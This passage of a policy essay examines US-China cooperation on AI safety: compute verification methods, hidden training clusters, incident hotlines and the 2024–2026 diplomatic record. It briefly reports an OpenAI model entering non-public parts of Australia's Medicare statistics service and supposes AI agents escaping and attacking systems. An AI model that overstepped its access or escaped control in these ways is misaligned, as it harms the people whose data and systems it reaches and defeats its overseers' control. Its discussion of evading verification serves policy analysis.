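AI is more like the aircraft than the warships, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. From space, a data centre running a chatbot looks the same as one training a cyberweapon, and it can switch quickly between the two. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Inspectors also pose an unusually direct risk to AI secrets, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

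Still, a computer can check one narrow fact and keep everything else secret. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of other missiles. Network fingerprints and neutral data centres could do something similar for AI, if both sides trusted the equipment.

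Inspectors can't check an undeclared data centre until they find it. An American demand to look for chips inside Chinese military bases, or a Chinese demand to search the National Security Agency, would raise the same problem as Saddam's palaces. A US-China agreement therefore seems most likely to fail over hidden sites. Tracking chips from the factory would reduce the need for such searches. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, a cheap precaution that either country could take now.

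Coe and Vaynman see some hope in third-party monitors, who could report whether a state was complying and nothing else, though both sides would have to trust them. Bad relations don't rule out a deal, since countries have reached arms-control agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks.

### The nuclear tests of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once tested their verification methods together before relying on them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* explains that they had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to check compliance held up ratification. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable placed near the bomb. The Soviets preferred seismic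 measurements, like those used for earthquakes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

In August 1988 Soviet scientists helped measure a nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia. The Nevada test cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviets even let the Americans drill a hole at Semipalatinsk with an American rig.

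After the second test, President Reagan called CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). He had favoured it from the start, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the treaty came into force in 1990.

An AI version could be much cheaper. The two countries could train a small model of no commercial value on a cluster fitted with both sides' sensors. One team would try to run a hidden job or falsify part of the log, and the other would try to catch it. Each country would learn how well its tools work against a capable opponent without revealing anything about its best models.

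The comparison is limited because in 1988 the two governments already had a signed treaty and a single number to measure, whereas the United States and China have agreed on neither for AI. A secret training run also wouldn't show up on the world's seismometers, which would have made a large nuclear explosion hard to hide.

### How long would it take to build?

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long most of these mechanisms would take. The table's estimate for network devices comes from Harack and colleagues.

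| Mechanism | Estimated time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared data centres | Available immediately | Governments have to grant access |
| Chip register | Under 1 year | Millions of existing chips |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Small or disguised sites |
| Monitored entrances and exits | Under 2 years | Permanent foreign presence |
| Devices on network links | Perhaps several months | Unknown cost and difficulty at full scale |
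| Secure processor beside each chip | Under 2 years, then time to fit it | Both sides must trust it |
| Location from timed replies | 2–4 years | Protecting the chip's secret key |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | 1–5 years | Some versions need new chips |
| Strong security built into AI chips | 3–5 years | Design, then replacement of old chips |

They give no firm date for re-running training, which needs a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues don't give one either, but they list detecting fake training records as an unsolved problem.

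Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. These estimates assume strong political support, and funding has been limited so far. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of hardware mechanisms, and another $2–10 million expected from a programme announced in 2025. The longer projects probably make little progress in years without much funding.

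### When small clusters are enough

All of this gets harder as algorithms improve, because a developer can reach the same ability with fewer chips. As a rough illustration, suppose an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach 10²⁶ operations, about the level at which South Korea gives models extra scrutiny. The last column assumes algorithms become three times as efficient each year for two years, so the same ability takes a ninth of the computation.

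| Hidden H100s | Could satellites find an undisguised site? | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very likely | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 8 years | 11 months |
| 100 | No | 79 years | 9 years |

On these assumptions, 1,000 hidden chips are not a major concern today, but in two years they could do in under a year a job that now takes 10,000 chips almost as long. A government could also split the work among ten sites with 1,000 chips each. Harack and colleagues assume that splitting up training this way will lose little efficiency, so that their proposals would still work if that proves true.

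A treaty could lower its threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch far more sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that defenders can understand and use new abilities before everyone has them.

Open-weight models shorten that period. A cybersecurity director quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says systems as capable as the leading ones can run on as few as 8 to 16 chips, though some designs need 72 or more. Inspectors might be able to check how a company trained such a model, but they couldn't track everyone who runs it afterwards.

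A secret project could also start from a published model and add only the forbidden part. One proposed treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten examine addresses this by reducing the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ for further training. At the rate assumed above, 100 chips in a shipping container would reach that limit in about a month.

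## How could cooperation be organised, and how far have governments gone?

A treaty that inspectors could enforce is probably years away, but rivals don't need one to exchange a test method or warn each other about an accident. The table lists seven possible arrangements, starting with the one that needs the least trust, and shows what each could do in the four areas.

| Arrangement | Interpretability | Guardrails | Evaluations | Monitoring |
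|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | Each country studies its own models | Each improves its own safeguards | Each tests before release | Each collects its own incident reports |
| Exchange of published methods | Tools and findings for open-weight models | Filter code, lessons from failures | Test methods and thresholds | Reporting forms |
| Meetings in a third country | Plans to repeat each other's studies | Shared hazard categories | Common rules for marking | Shared definitions, practice alerts |
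| Incident line | Almost nothing | Warning that a safeguard has failed | Warning that a test has escaped | Its main purpose |
| Joint projects | Searching for planted behaviour in open-weight models | Filters in both languages | Testing the same models together | Tracking agents on the public internet |
| Shared research cluster | Larger experiments | Attacks on experimental safeguards | Sealed tests of closed models | Trials of monitoring tools |
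| Binding agreement with inspection | Little, until a tool can prove what a model aims at | Minimum safeguards that inspectors check | Required tests and limits | Inspection of chips and data centres |

Governments don't have to follow the list in order. The US and China have already agreed to set up an incident line, although they have no common way of testing models.

### Acting in parallel

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer, whatever the other does, because it thinks this is essential to its own security. The two would still talk, to exchange testing methods and so that neither assumes the other is ignoring safety. Sheehan would welcome a binding agreement, but it isn't his immediate goal.

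Sheehan thinks Americans can also learn from China. China has spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models, and experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy the parts of that system that enforce censorship, but an American regulator could still study how China keeps its standards up to date.

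MacCarthy and Schonander take the same approach and would rule out bargaining altogether, so neither side would make a safety measure conditional on the other adopting it too. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example. In their view, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each already wanted to keep humans in control.

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite both proposals, consider them too ambitious for now.

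An example with invented numbers shows what parallel action can and can't do. Each country is deciding whether to test a model before release and whether to delay the release by six months.

| | Test before release | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the country that acts | 3 | 8 |
| Harm it avoids at home | 5 | 5 |
| Harm it avoids in the other country | 4 | 4 |
| Its result if it acts alone | +2 | −3 |
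| Result for each if both act | +6 | +1 |

Each country would run the test without an agreement, because the benefits at home are enough to make it worthwhile. Neither would delay alone, even though both would gain if both delayed. Promises wouldn't be enough, because a country that broke its promise while the other kept it would get 4 instead of 1. The countries would need an agreement and a way to detect cheating.

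Most of what the experts propose to share would help a country even if its rivals did not do the same. For example, a company that filters weapons knowledge out of its training data protects its own country first. Red lines are harder, because a country might have to give up an ability that its rival could keep. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough if the technology becomes more dangerous.

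### Sharing methods, places and machines

Exchanging **published methods** adds little risk, and American export rules generally don't apply to research that anyone can read. Kyle Chan of Brookings also suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The drawback is that the most worrying discoveries often concern models that only their developers have seen.

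A **third country** can help with some practical problems. Singapore has brought employees of OpenAI and Alibaba to the same conferences, and it led the international tests of AI agents in languages including Mandarin. It could keep each side's test questions sealed until both had finished marking. It also belongs to the network of AI institutes that excludes China, so it could collect Chinese comments on the network's guides without anyone having to decide whether China should join. But a host can't make either government send the right people, as the 2024 talks in Geneva showed.

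**Joint projects** require more trust because each team depends on the other's work. They may also need a new legal basis if governments run them. The United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024 but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. Universities can still study open-weight models together without a government agreement, although their lawyers may object.

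A **shared research cluster** would be the most expensive of these arrangements. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is an encouraging precedent because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. However, the members signed the agreement in 2006 and are still building the reactor. A cluster for safety research could be much smaller, perhaps a few hundred rented chips in Singapore running open-weight models.

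A shared computing cluster with American chips might now conflict with American law. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The cluster would presumably need an exemption. The partners would also have to decide who approves each experiment and what happens to the machines if relations collapse.

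### An incident line

An incident line requires less of the two countries than a joint project, because the caller chooses what to reveal. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described a direct channel that would let the US and China promptly warn each other of a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). As EconoTimes points out, the public statements don't specify who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what the other side should do after a warning.

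These details matter more than the connection itself. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The state-affiliated Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) raises similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wants China and the United States to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to include, with consequences for a side that fails to report. That would make a telephone line more like a binding agreement, and neither government has publicly committed to it.

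Setting the threshold for a warning will be difficult. According to Lim and Kok, the September proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. Such a high threshold would keep trivial reports off the line, but it would probably have excluded the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. The two countries could use an emergency line for serious cases and exchange reports of less serious ones every few months.

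A government also can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. The Australian government learned of this only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a close US ally can go three months without being told, a direct line between the US and Chinese governments won't help much unless companies have to tell their own governments quickly.

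The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notices such as advance warning of missile launches. Staff who do this regularly know whom to contact and what a normal message looks like. A communication line for AI could work similarly, with regular messages about minor incidents and practice alerts.

### Who is China's counterpart?

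China has no single equivalent of CAISI or AISI, the American and British testing institutes. The closest by name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 and presents itself as their Chinese counterpart. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, and doesn't have a large testing staff of its own.

The right Chinese counterpart for an American institute probably depends on the task. Shanghai AI Lab has the most relevant experience with evaluations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology manages the Chinese companies' safety commitments, so it is a natural partner on guardrails. For incident reports, the Cyberspace Administration has more authority because it regulates generative AI services and cybersecurity reporting, but it also enforces censorship, which would make it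 an awkward partner.

For now, China and the United States discuss AI partly through their trade negotiators. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism took place in September, during the mechanism's eighth round. When a journalist asked in October when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

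This arrangement has the advantage that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But it also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, close to the subject that many experts most want to keep separate from it.

Singer argues that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sheehan agrees, because he doubts that a country would do the difficult work of making AI safe as a half-hearted concession. If Chinese officials want only a bargain, he would walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander add that the United States, for its part, shouldn't use safety talks to hold back Chinese models or to press China to give up open-weight releases.

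The controls have changed with the wider relationship, which makes them hard to ignore. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States eased some of them, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths until November 2026. The new American restrictions came later, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think these will test the détente. The two leaders still discussed AI that week, so they kept those talks separate from the dispute over controls at least once.

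### Lists and visas

Sanctions lists can rule out some of the most suitable partners. Z.ai, for example, signed the Seoul safety commitments, and its staff helped write a risk framework for open-weight models. But in January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the company, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List, and in March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. American organisations need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to listed organisations.

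The rules don't ban all contact, and published research remains exempt. But a university lawyer who sees a name on the list may advise against even a permitted project. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem, without removing anyone from the list, by publicly naming a few safety activities that need no licence, such as agreeing on marking rules or testing open-weight models.

Travel is another difficulty. A 2020 American proclamation suspended entry for many Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which brings civilian technology into the armed forces. Since Chinese universities often do some defence research, a safety specialist may have trouble showing that the rule doesn't apply to them. Meeting in Singapore removes the need for an American visa, though a researcher may still worry about how the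 trip will look at home.

### The official record

The two governments have met on AI several times, mostly at or around summits:

| Date | Meeting | What came of it on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No joint statement |
| May 2026 | Trump-Xi summit in Beijing | Agreement to hold an official dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trade consultations in the United States | First AI dialogue within the trade mechanism |
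| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington | Agreement on a standing dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen | General support for guardrails and human control |

The Geneva talks failed largely because the two delegations came to discuss different things. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion soon moved from technical questions to politics and trade. To avoid a repeat, MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. They mention a rumour that China may send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most powerful leaders, who would add authority but not technical knowledge.

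China confirmed the Beijing agreement four days after the summit ended. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI. The statement included no date or agenda for the dialogue.

The Washington summit produced more. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), it ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Both governments then published short texts about the dialogue and the channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes side by side. The texts are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. But they state only an intention to build the channel, and neither mentions tests, safeguards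 or research.

The two texts use different names for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's version, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept "artificial intelligence". The difference may be harmless, but it is discouraging because the two sides will have to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

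Chinese officials told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been too short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said officials had held technical conversations but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent was more upbeat that week. EconoTimes reports that he expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, though China's public summary listed neither subject.

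After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that "it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" but said the two leaders hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. These positions can be consistent, but it is hard to know which safeguards he had in mind.

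Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which would go well beyond the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile might be allowed under the second wording but not the first.

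The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Perhaps the leaders agreed on the principle and only one side chose to publicise it, but at present the only evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement.

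The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), by Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled for that month. Abiri thought the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Governments have gone further on monitoring than on the other three areas, agreeing to create a channel for incidents. Evaluations are on the agenda that Bessent described but not on the one China published. The two presidents have approved guardrails in general terms but haven't agreed on what they should be. Interpretability doesn't appear in any of these official statements or in the scientists' statements at IDAIS.

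California might move faster than Washington. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try out cooperation first and build a framework others might later adopt. Its law already requires incident reports, so state officials could compare definitions and forms with Chinese experts. But California can't lift an export control, issue a visa or speak for American intelligence agencies.

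### Wider forums

The UN dialogue of July 2026 included the many countries that the US-China talks leave out. It can help them compare policies, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or order a test. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, and suggested basing it in Shanghai. It could help developing countries gain skills and computing power. American participation seems unlikely while Trump opposes global rules on AI. He did so in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the Chinese proposal separate from the technical talks, so that a dispute over who leads global governance doesn't delay an exchange about testing.

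### What happened to earlier promises

Sceptics can point to several disappointments, including the agreement on hacking that Presidents Xi and Obama reached in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial gain, and they set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for cybercrime cases. Chinese hacking of American companies fell around that time, but the decline had begun before the agreement, so other causes probably contributed. By late 2018 senior American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, which China denied.

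Political disputes can also halt cooperation on subjects with no obvious military importance. In 2022, when China broke off military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, illegal migration and crime. It could easily have suspended an AI dialogue too, even one that both sides described as purely technical.

In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The two countries had a working telephone line, but Beijing declined the call. Sceptics reasonably ask why an AI hotline would do better.

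These cases are strong evidence against relying on a promise to give up something valuable when cheating is hard to prove, as a ban on dangerous AI abilities would require. They are much weaker evidence against parallel action, because a country that improves its own tests keeps the improvement even if the other side stops attending meetings. The insight into Chinese AI that Chow's former officials hope for also does not depend on China keeping its word.

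Suspended cooperation can also resume. In Shenzhen, Xi praised joint work on drugs and the return of illegal migrants, both of which China had suspended in 2022. Narrow notification arrangements sometimes survive very bad relations. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Unlike the AI line, though, that arrangement had been in routine use for decades.

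Whether a government answers may depend on what the call is about. If an American company's AI agents escape and the White House calls Beijing to explain which systems they might attack, China has a strong reason to answer. A call asking whether an attack came from a Chinese model would be much more like Austin's call, because answering could mean admitting fault. The two countries could therefore begin with warnings about their own systems and leave accusations to other channels. They could also send a test message every week, so that if one side stopped replying, the other would find out before it had something urgent to report.
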